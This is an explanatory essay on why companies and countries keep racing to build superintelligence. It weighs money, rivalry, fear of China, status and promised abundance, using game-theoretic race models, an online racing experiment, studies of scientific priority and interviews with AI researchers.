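The agreements could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never carried out the threat. While they were in force, an employee who thought the company was reckless risked losing a large part of their savings by saying so. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, but the agreements must have made public criticism from former staff rarer. Ordinary equity rules can have a similar effect without a gag clause. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before its waiting period was over and forfeited his shares.

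### What greed doesn't explain

Some people in AI have reportedly turned down very large offers, but this is weak evidence that they care about more than money, because most of them kept valuable shares in another AI company. Amodei said in 2025 that some of his staff at Anthropic had rejected enormous offers from Meta, and that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Anthropic's staff did very well financially by staying. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had refused a package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed the description, and Tulloch joined the company about two months later.

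The founders' wealth is a bigger difficulty for the money explanation. Musk is the richest person in the world and was already a billionaire when he helped to start OpenAI. Altman was a successful investor, and told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although he has invested in companies that do business with it. An extra billion dollars can add very little to the comfort of someone who already has several, and such a person has an unusually pleasant life to lose if AI goes wrong. A billionaire motivated only by greed, who believed AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, would do better to retire and hope that others did the same.

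Money can influence even people who have no interest in luxury. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge costs them nothing until they pay, and the 20% they keep would still be a fortune. Even if they are sincere and don't want most of the money for themselves, they may want it just as much. Someone who plans to spend billions on curing malaria has as strong a financial reason to make Anthropic succeed as someone who plans to buy yachts, and may feel much better about it. Musk's goal of building a city on Mars would give him a similar reason to want money.

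A long slump in AI shares would help separate these explanations. If the builders are mainly after wealth, many should lose interest when the wealth disappears. The evidence would be imperfect, because a slump would also cut funding for chips and data centres, so even a completely selfless company would have to slow down.

Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as part of a "trap", a prize so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Quartz replied that Amodei is in the trap himself, "collecting revenue". That is true, but if he gave up his shares and closed Anthropic, investors would probably move much of the capital that now pays for Claude to its competitors.

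## Why does no company or country stop first?

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the others would go on building frontier AI with one fewer competitor. Each of them could make the same argument about itself. Rivalry might therefore keep every company going even if everyone in the industry was frightened of AI and didn't care about money. That would make AI a collective action problem, like a concert where everyone stays standing because anyone who sat down alone would lose their view.

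The usual argument for not stopping is that if we don't build it, a rival will. Whether that is a good reason to build depends on how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much safer everyone would be if one company stopped.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are trying to build superintelligence. The first to succeed wins a prize worth *W*, and the other gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, each company loses *D*, whichever one caused it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the probability of catastrophe is *p*. If only one races, it is sure to win, and the probability of catastrophe is *q*, which may be lower than *p* because a company with no close rival can spend longer on testing.

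Suppose also that A is certain B will race. If A races too, it can expect

(1 − *p*) × *W*/2 − *p* × *D*,

which is half the prize if all goes well, minus the expected cost of a catastrophe. If A holds back, it can't win, but it still suffers if B causes a catastrophe, so it expects −*q* × *D*. Racing is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *W*/2 > (*p* − *q*) × *D*.

The left side is the value of A's chance at the prize. On the right, *D* is multiplied only by *p* − *q*, the part of the risk A can remove by holding back.

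Suppose developers A and B have equal chances at a prize worth 10, and the risk of disaster is 20% if both race and 10% if only one does. If B is already racing, joining the race gives A an expected prize of 4 (80% of 5) and raises the risk by ten percentage points. A should hold back only if *D*, its loss from a disaster, is more than 40, or four times the value of the prize.

If B would be just as dangerous on its own, *q* equals *p* and the right side is zero. A should then race whether its loss from a catastrophe, *D*, is 40 or 40 million, because it faces the same danger either way. This is the replacement argument from a company's point of view. If A thinks B is so careless that the world is safer with A in the race, *q* is greater than *p*, and a larger *D* gives A more reason to race.

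All this assumes that B will race whatever A does. The next table shows what A can expect in each case without that assumption, if the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 50, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whenever anyone races.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −6 | −2 |
| A holds back | −10 | 0 |

If B races, A does better by racing. But if B holds back, A does better by holding back, because a prize of 10 isn't worth a 20% chance of losing 50. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each is tempted to chase a rabbit instead if he doubts that the other will keep hunting the stag. If both companies trust each other to hold back, neither has a reason to race.

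In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. With the same prize and risk, the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma if *D* is between 20 and 40. If *D* is above 40, they are in a stag hunt, so both could stop if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, applies this reasoning to the real competition. It assumes that the winner uses its AI to take from the loser, so losing is as bad as winning is good. Mutual restraint is then stable if the probability of doom is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 25% if it is three times as bad. Amodei puts the chance that civilisation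 collapses at 10% to 25%. If he thinks a collapse would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, he and an equally worried rival could both stop, provided each was sure the other would stop too.

But some of his rivals are less worried. Mark Zuckerberg dismisses the danger of extinction, so by his reckoning the expected harm from a catastrophe is close to zero, and Meta should race whatever anyone else does. Companies that are afraid can't count on restraint from one that isn't, so one unworried company is enough to make the others' fear irrelevant to their decisions, unless their own restraint would noticeably reduce the risk.

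### Deploying an AI that might not be safe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) looks at the end of the race, when two players must each decide whether to deploy a superhuman AI that may not be aligned. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment. If the AI is aligned, that player gets its full value and the other gets nothing, but if it isn't, both suffer the catastrophe.

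For example, suppose that deploying an AI costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and each player loses 40 in a catastrophe. If the rival would otherwise deploy, the risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so deploying first is better as long as 80% of the AI's value is more than 1, or its value is above 1.25. For a player with no rival, 80% of the value would have to cover both the cost of 1 and an expected loss of 8, so the AI would have to be worth more than 11.25.

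Between 1.25 and 11.25, each player is willing to deploy an AI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 80 instead of 40, the upper limit would rise to 21.25 and the lower limit would stay the same. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the players from deploying, and it widens the range in which they deploy against their own interests.

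Tan contrasts AI deployment with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy also holds back, so both sides become more reluctant to attack as the weapons become more destructive. A company that doesn't deploy first gets no such protection from a rival's AI.

*D* drops out here for the same reason as in the two-company race, and under the same condition. Tan compares deploying an AI with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous one at the same moment. This leaves out the option of both players waiting while safety research continues, which in Tan's model would raise the chance that the AI was aligned. Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, included mutual restraint in a 2025 model and found that it could be stable if the risk was large enough. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before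 the race begins, whereas each side must now assume that the other is going ahead. But the algebra can't prove this claim about how companies and governments will behave.

The size of the suicide region also depends on how little the loser gets. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed about 47% of the AI's value, both players would wait as long as was best for them jointly. Commercial competition in AI has not been winner-takes-all so far. Anthropic started years behind OpenAI and is now worth more. People who expect superintelligence to overpower everyone else would answer that this experience doesn't show what the loser of the final race would get.

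Tan also suggests why the most frightened people might race hardest. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 40, that reduction is worth 4. This outweighs the loss of 1 from deploying, so the player should deploy even an AI that earns nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Jacob Coxon described the same reasoning among Anthropic's staff. Two rivals can both reason this way, but at least one must be wrong about whose AI is more dangerous.

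### More rivals, and better information about them

When Kyle Kosic joined xAI, he thought another competitor would make AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that another competitor made AI less safe in most of the cases it modelled.

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. The model also assigns a number, called "enmity", to how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

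Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster if enmity is 1 and the maximum skill is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams in the race makes cutting corners on safety more attractive. If a team doesn't know how skilled any team is, including itself, a small cut in safety gives it the same advantage however many rivals it has. But it bears the added risk only if it wins, which is less likely with four rivals than with one.

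Information about rivals can be dangerous because a team can use it to see when a small cut in safety would decide the race. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader has to reduce its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The closer the second team is in skill, the more the leader has to reduce its safety.

There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing, it can be safer for them to know everyone's skill than only their own. Lower enmity always makes the race safer. Halving it in the five-team race reduces the risk from 60% to 20% if the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, and from 67% to about 45% if they know only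 their own or everyone's.

AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, so they know a good deal about one another's abilities. Tan expects closer monitoring to have mixed effects. Proof that a rival is far behind would let the leader slow down, but proof that a rival is about to succeed could provoke the other side into deploying something unsafe.

Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic or worked out how much either could gain by skipping precautions, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also consider only the danger of an accident. Merging all the companies might reduce that danger but would create the monopoly that Kosic feared.

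*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also supports the conclusion that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause doom. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This resembles Tan's suicide region, except that the firms choose how much to spend on safety rather than when to deploy. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources or the entry of a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

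### What people did in a racing game

These models show what players who calculate perfectly would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed real people. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as competing companies. The main analysis included 338 of them.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points if the opponent chose safe development and 2 if the opponent didn't, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

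But winners could lose all their points in a setback. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk and kept their points from each round, however often they had played unsafe.

At the highest level of risk, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7 points each over nine rounds, while two who always played safe could expect 59. But a player who always played safe against a reckless opponent could expect only 5.4.

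The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was practically no difference. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but found no significant relationship.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and the paper is inconsistent about the result. According to one figure caption, players in that group took fewer risks than the others, but the tables and discussion imply that they took more. The second reading makes more sense, since those players had much less to fear.

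After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would play unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. People who played unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only just (*p* = 0.048). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effects of the opponent's last move and of race position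 both narrowly missed significance.

Patterns that researchers find after looking at the data need testing on new players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game, but this isn't a replication with people. The models shared no strategy, and a model that could recall the rules could not always keep track of the game.

The experiment also differs from AI development because its risk was private. A player who held back was safe from the other player's recklessness, while a company that holds back is still in danger if somebody else builds a superintelligence that kills everyone. The players therefore had a stronger reason to be careful than AI companies do, and they still often played unsafe. But they stood to lose only points in an online game, and an executive who fears for their children's lives may behave differently, so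 the results can't show how company leaders would respond to a shared risk.

### The argument about China

A government can end a race between companies in its own country by imposing the same rules on all of them. Opponents of AI regulation often reply that China would then win, which turns a race between companies into one between countries.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so a country that was months behind might stay behind permanently. He thought a treaty would be unstable because either side could break it and race ahead. But he argued that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could use some of that lead to work on safety and then negotiate from a position of strength. Later that year, a commission set up by the US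 Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Hunter Ash, a writer quoted in the stag hunt essay, adds that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons for years without firing them and still retaliate if another country fires first. But people who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with.

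Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They accept for most of the argument that AGI could arrive soon and that controlling it might allow one country to dominate the others. But a country in a hurry has less time to make its AI safe, and it gains nothing by finishing first if it loses control of the AI.

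Solving alignment would not remove the other dangers they describe. A small group could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A rival that expected to lose might start a war first, possibly a nuclear one. People might also hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors were doing so, until they no longer controlled their own institutions. Governments would need time for laws and agreements to deal with these dangers, and a race would leave them little of it.

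Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals, since it might need to be far ahead, not merely first. They thought such a lead would be hard to keep because AI companies could not yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with numbers meant only to rank the outcomes. A supporter of racing might give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because of the added danger, and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because domination is uncertain.

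These changes alone don't make holding back the better choice. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So in this table, a country never does worse by racing. The case against racing also needs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is.

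Their reply is more convincing against the idea that a lead would improve safety. A lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to wait while the United States gains a decisive advantage.

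The fear of losing is still a serious motive. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be defeat. In the stag hunt essay's model, the prospect of a terrible defeat makes racing more attractive to a country that expects its rival to race, but makes no difference to one that expects its rival to hold back, because then nobody loses. So however bad a Chinese victory would be, it is a reason to race only for someone who thinks China might race, and Americans disagree about whether it might.

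### Is there really a race?

Companies in the United States are competing to build stronger AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded partly in response to the companies already in the field. Each could explain why its arrival would help, but each also gave the others another competitor to worry about. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about the effect of extra teams, these attempts to make AI safer may together have made it more dangerous.

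China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if it acts mainly to reach AGI before others do, so a country can spend heavily on AI for economic reasons without racing. In 2025 they argued that no such race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models.

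Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view of China in October 2026. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export limits and has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

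Much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies, which benefit if Congress decides that regulation would help an enemy. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats, but accept that some of the people involved believe what they say. The companies' interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. A secret Chinese programme would leave little public evidence, so the lack of such evidence is only moderately reassuring.

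Companies can start a race because they wrongly believe they are already in one. In the earlier example of companies A and B, the prize is 10, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a catastrophe costs each company 50. If A doesn't know what B will do, it does better by racing when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will race. If B reasons the same way, both can end up racing, with an expected loss of 6 each, although each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do so.

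If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, A should race only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to race. So the size of the catastrophe matters, except to someone who is certain that the rival will race. People who call the race inevitable are asking their listeners to be that certain. The danger of a self-fulfilling belief is greater between the United States and China than between American companies, which have good evidence that at least one competitor will not stop voluntarily.

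The American companies might continue even if they had proof that China was not racing, because they have other reasons to build AI. Nearly all the scientists at Los Alamos kept working on the atomic bomb after learning that Germany was no longer competing with them.

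## What does status have to do with it?

Some builders may also want to be known as the people who created superintelligence. Greed is a weak explanation for why people who already have more money than they can spend keep building, and so is fear of China if China isn't racing.

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Unlike money, it is relative. If OpenAI doubled everyone's pay, all its staff would be richer, but none would rise in rank. A researcher can become the most admired in the field only by displacing whoever held that position before. So a billionaire who can already buy anything may still compete with rivals for status.

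### Why scientists race to be first

In science, status goes above all to whoever makes a discovery first. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained why in 1957. Once scientists publish a finding, anyone can use it for free, and all they keep is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the discovery (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). Someone who makes the same discovery a month later has worked just as hard but adds little to what is already known.

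Scientists have therefore fought over priority for centuries. Newton and Leibniz quarrelled about who invented calculus, and two governments had to settle a dispute over who discovered HIV. Merton did not think vanity explained such fights, since even modest scientists took part in them. When James Watson published a memoir in 1968 about the race to find the structure of DNA, many readers thought it showed a new, more competitive kind of scientist. Merton called this a myth in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1968).

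#### What coming second costs

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how much structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, gain from being first. These biologists upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper comes out. Hill and Stein counted it as a race when two teams uploaded the same protein before either could see the other's work. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017.

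The team that came second received 21% fewer citations, meaning references in other scientists' papers. If the winner's paper had 100 citations, the loser's would have 79, or 44% of the two papers' total. Most of the gap arose because the loser's paper tended to appear in a less prestigious journal. Scientists on the losing team also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and those new to the field received 34% fewer.

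Existing reputation also mattered. A famous laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations to the two papers, while an obscure laboratory that beat a famous one received only 46%, less than the laboratory it had beaten.

So scientists who come second lose some credit, but far from all of it. They expect to lose much more than they do. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected the loser of a race to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. They also thought they had a 27% chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it, when the real figure was about 3%. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine.

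#### What the hurry does to the work

A second study, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examines whether competition for credit makes science worse. A team that takes longer produces better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising problems attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush work on the problems that mattered most.

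They predicted how often others would cite a protein's structure, using what scientists could have known about the protein in advance, such as its type and how many papers had already discussed it. Then they compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams working on promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race and finished about two and a half months sooner, but their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. They measured quality with the archive's technical scores, such as how fine a detail the data can show, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

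Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality of the work. But controlling for protein size, which predicts difficulty, changed the result little. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to fill gaps in the archive. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. Their work was also worse on the more promising proteins, but the decline was less steep. Difficulty should affect all scientists, so the difference between the groups suggests that competition caused some of the decline in quality.

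An experiment by Hill and Stein had a similar result. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. Those told that a rival was very probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. The group expecting a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers, although fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted across all fields completed the survey.

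### How much of this carries over to AI

Hill and Stein say another field would produce the same results as structural biology only if its researchers agreed on which problems were promising, lost something by coming second, and did worse work when they had less time. Frontier AI seems to meet all three conditions. The companies agree that superintelligence is the prize, each fears being late, and safety testing takes time. Some advances in AI may depend more on sudden insight than on steady effort, but the testing would still suffer if a company hurried.

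In most of these races the biologists didn't stand to make a fortune, so their behaviour suggests that competition for credit can make careful professionals cut corners even with little financial motive. It doesn't show how much the desire for credit adds to that pressure when a company also stands to gain customers and investors by being first.

Biologists overestimate how much they lose by coming second. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers do too, but if they do, they may be racing harder than even their own interests justify.

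Later teams redid many of the rushed protein structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. But if a rushed superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

### What AI researchers say in private

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier AI companies. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her about them in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

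Sun asked people why they were building something they thought might destroy millions of jobs and perhaps kill everyone. The most common answer was probably that AI would make the world far better if it went well. Many also believed that somebody would build it whatever they did. Some added that they could make it safer by taking part, and might as well get a share of the wealth. A few influential people, not necessarily at AI companies, didn't much care whether humans stayed in charge.

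Nobody on Sun's list said they were working on AI to be admired, but that is weak evidence against status as a motive, because people rarely admit to it, even to themselves. Sun's evidence about status comes mainly from how people in Silicon Valley joke and insult one another.

#### "Doomer" as an insult

A doomer is someone who expects or fears catastrophe from AI, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down. Most people who use the word "doomer" mean it as an insult. In a 2025 essay, *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, Sun called being a doomer or a decel "the lowest-status thing a person can be".

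She attributes this to three beliefs that Silicon Valley's quarrelling factions share: that technology drives progress, that brilliant individuals need freedom from bureaucrats, and that markets work better than any alternative. A doomer who asks the government to slow AI down goes against all three. The insult has also spread to Washington, where David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Even Dario Amodei has distanced himself from "doomerism".

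Some young companies have gained attention by sounding as irresponsible as possible. Sun told 80,000 Hours that this "vice signalling" had become edgy and cool. One of her examples is Mechanize, whose mission is to "enable the full automation of the economy" (Sun, 2026, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*). Another is Cluely, which advertised its software with the slogan "Cheat on everything". Founders can attract attention this way without believing their slogans, so the slogans are better evidence of what the audience admires than of what the founders want.

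#### Fear of the permanent underclass

The young people Sun met also worried about falling into a "permanent underclass". On this view, people have only a few years left to get rich before AI and robots can do all the work. After that, the owners of AI would stay rich, and everyone else would stay poor because nobody would need their labour. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told Sun that his friends believe this year is their "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

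This fear is about both money and status. Being unable to pay the rent would be miserable even if nobody else could pay it either, but an underclass can exist only if somebody is above it. Some of the people Sun describes in her 2025 essay had no reason to fear poverty but still compared themselves with people who had more. A venture capitalist told her that her income of $180,000 made her "lower class", then complained that he couldn't afford to host parties in Greek villas like the ones he attended. A man at a book club was ashamed that his OpenAI bonus would bring him only $300,000, because others were getting $1 million.

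Sun says that most talk of a permanent underclass is joking, and that most people don't literally believe in it. But she has met many young workers who chose AI companies because they feared being trapped in it. A friend studying for a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the cohort had decided to finish early and join an AI company. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people who find the work distasteful may still take it because they expect few chances to make money later.

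#### Status and scarce talent

Sun thinks status affects AI mainly by influencing where talented people work. Very few people can do frontier research, which is why companies have offered individuals pay packages of $100 million. If ambitious graduates come to see caution as embarrassing, more of them will work on making AI powerful and fewer on making it safe. The insult could therefore change the course of AI even if it doesn't sway any executives.

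The mechanism is plausible, but Sun's examples provide little evidence for it. The Berkeley students were moving from universities to AI companies, and high pay could explain that even if nobody had ever used the word "doomer". To isolate the effect of status, researchers would have to follow people choosing between safety research and other AI work at similar salaries.

Her account has other limits. She is one journalist, and nobody can check what anonymous people told her off the record. She talked to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, and reports what "almost everyone" or "a lot of people" said without giving numbers. According to *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026), her New York Times article on the underclass drew on more than 50 interviews, but these included economists and policymakers as well as AI researchers. She says on her website that some of her material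 comes from eavesdropping at house parties, where people may exaggerate.

Informal access also has advantages. Sun found that, in private, people in the industry were much more worried about jobs, but they "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". A survey or a recorded interview might have captured only the optimism.

### Where worrying earns respect

The insult has less force inside the AI companies. Sun told 80,000 Hours that she was mostly describing investors and start-up founders, and that many people at frontier companies are doomers in the ordinary sense. Technical safety researchers have money, colleagues and respect. She partly credits Geoffrey Hinton, because it is hard to dismiss the fear of AI as ignorance when one of the field's most celebrated scientists shares it.

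In another essay, *chinese peptide physiognomy*, Sun ranks LessWrong veterans among the highest-status people at frontier AI companies. LessWrong is the online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, where many of the arguments about superintelligence developed. The companies compete to hire these people, though an investor might sneer at them. Sun suggests that an executive who doesn't care about safety might pretend to, because the best researchers do care and would otherwise work elsewhere.

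Sun says that concern about extinction carries more stigma in journalism and policy. Colleagues may mock a reporter who takes it seriously or assume that an AI company is behind it. If she is right, status may silence independent critics more than it keeps people out of safety research.

Warning the public can also bring fame and praise. It made Jacob Coxon famous, and Andrew Ng thinks the praise turns some people into alarmists. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with Hinton and other worried experts, calls the doomers a "small but influential community".

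The desire for status can therefore lead people to build AI or to denounce it, depending on whose approval they want. This makes status easy to misuse as an explanation. A critic can say that Amodei, who builds AI, and Coxon, who quit, are both after glory, and nothing either man does could prove the critic wrong.

### Telling status-seeking from sincere ambition

A person can want to cure a disease and also want to be admired for curing it. According to Merton, science depends on combining the two motives, because it honours people for discoveries that are useful to everyone else. Someone's enjoyment of admiration therefore doesn't show that they needed it to do the work.

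People's choices before the work brought any admiration are better evidence of their motives. In 2010, when Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind, most investors thought that trying to build superintelligence was eccentric. According to Sun, who was reading a biography of Hassabis, the company was running out of money until Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it because he personally believed in the idea. People who wanted the respect of their peers in 2010 had safer ways to get it. The founders might have been gambling on much greater glory later, but they must at least have thought the project could work. A graduate's decision to join an AI company in 2026 is weaker evidence of such belief, because AI companies are now among the most desirable employers in San Francisco.

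A coordinated slowdown would also affect people with these two motives differently. If every company took twice as long, one would still finish first, so someone who cared only about winning would lose little, as long as the delay didn't let others catch up. Someone who wanted to cure diseases would lose years in which patients were dying. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown. That fits the status explanation if they expected to keep their lead, but it would also fit if they feared AI.

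Researchers could also borrow Hill and Stein's comparison with the structural-genomics groups. They would need an AI laboratory with staff and equipment similar to the companies', but which gained neither fame nor customers by being first. If it tested its most impressive models more thoroughly than the companies did, the rewards for being first would be a likely reason for the difference. This would still not separate the effect of fame from that of profit, unless the laboratory offered one without the other.

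The most direct test of whether status motivates builders would be to ask one to step aside for a competitor who was ahead and at least as careful. Someone who only wanted humanity to have safe superintelligence should be relieved, while someone who wanted to be its creator would be disappointed. But builders seldom agree that a competitor is as careful as they are. Court documents show that OpenAI's founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI, but they could have wanted that either because they craved the credit or because they distrusted Google.

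## Could the promise of abundance be worth the risk?

People sometimes accept a serious risk of death because they expect something good in return, as patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation. The heads of AI companies expect AI to bring abundance, which they describe as vast wealth, cures for most diseases or freedom from work. Someone who believed this might accept a 10% chance of extinction to build AI, even if they weren't greedy, afraid of rivals or hungry for admiration.

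Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how good the outcome would have to be to justify the risk. In most of their calculations, wealth alone justifies fairly little risk, but a much longer life can justify a lot.

### What the builders promise

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that with these and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider new ways of sharing the wealth. His condition was that the world should first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

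Musk promises a "universal high income". "There will be no poverty in the future," he wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to bother saving for retirement. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years, like growing vegetables that you could buy in a shop. But he has also warned of social unrest and asked whether people who got everything they wanted would find that their lives had lost meaning.

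Amodei's promises are mainly about medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, so he thought another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend", according to notes on the essay by AI for Less Suffering. By January 2026 he was worried that these prospects made AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

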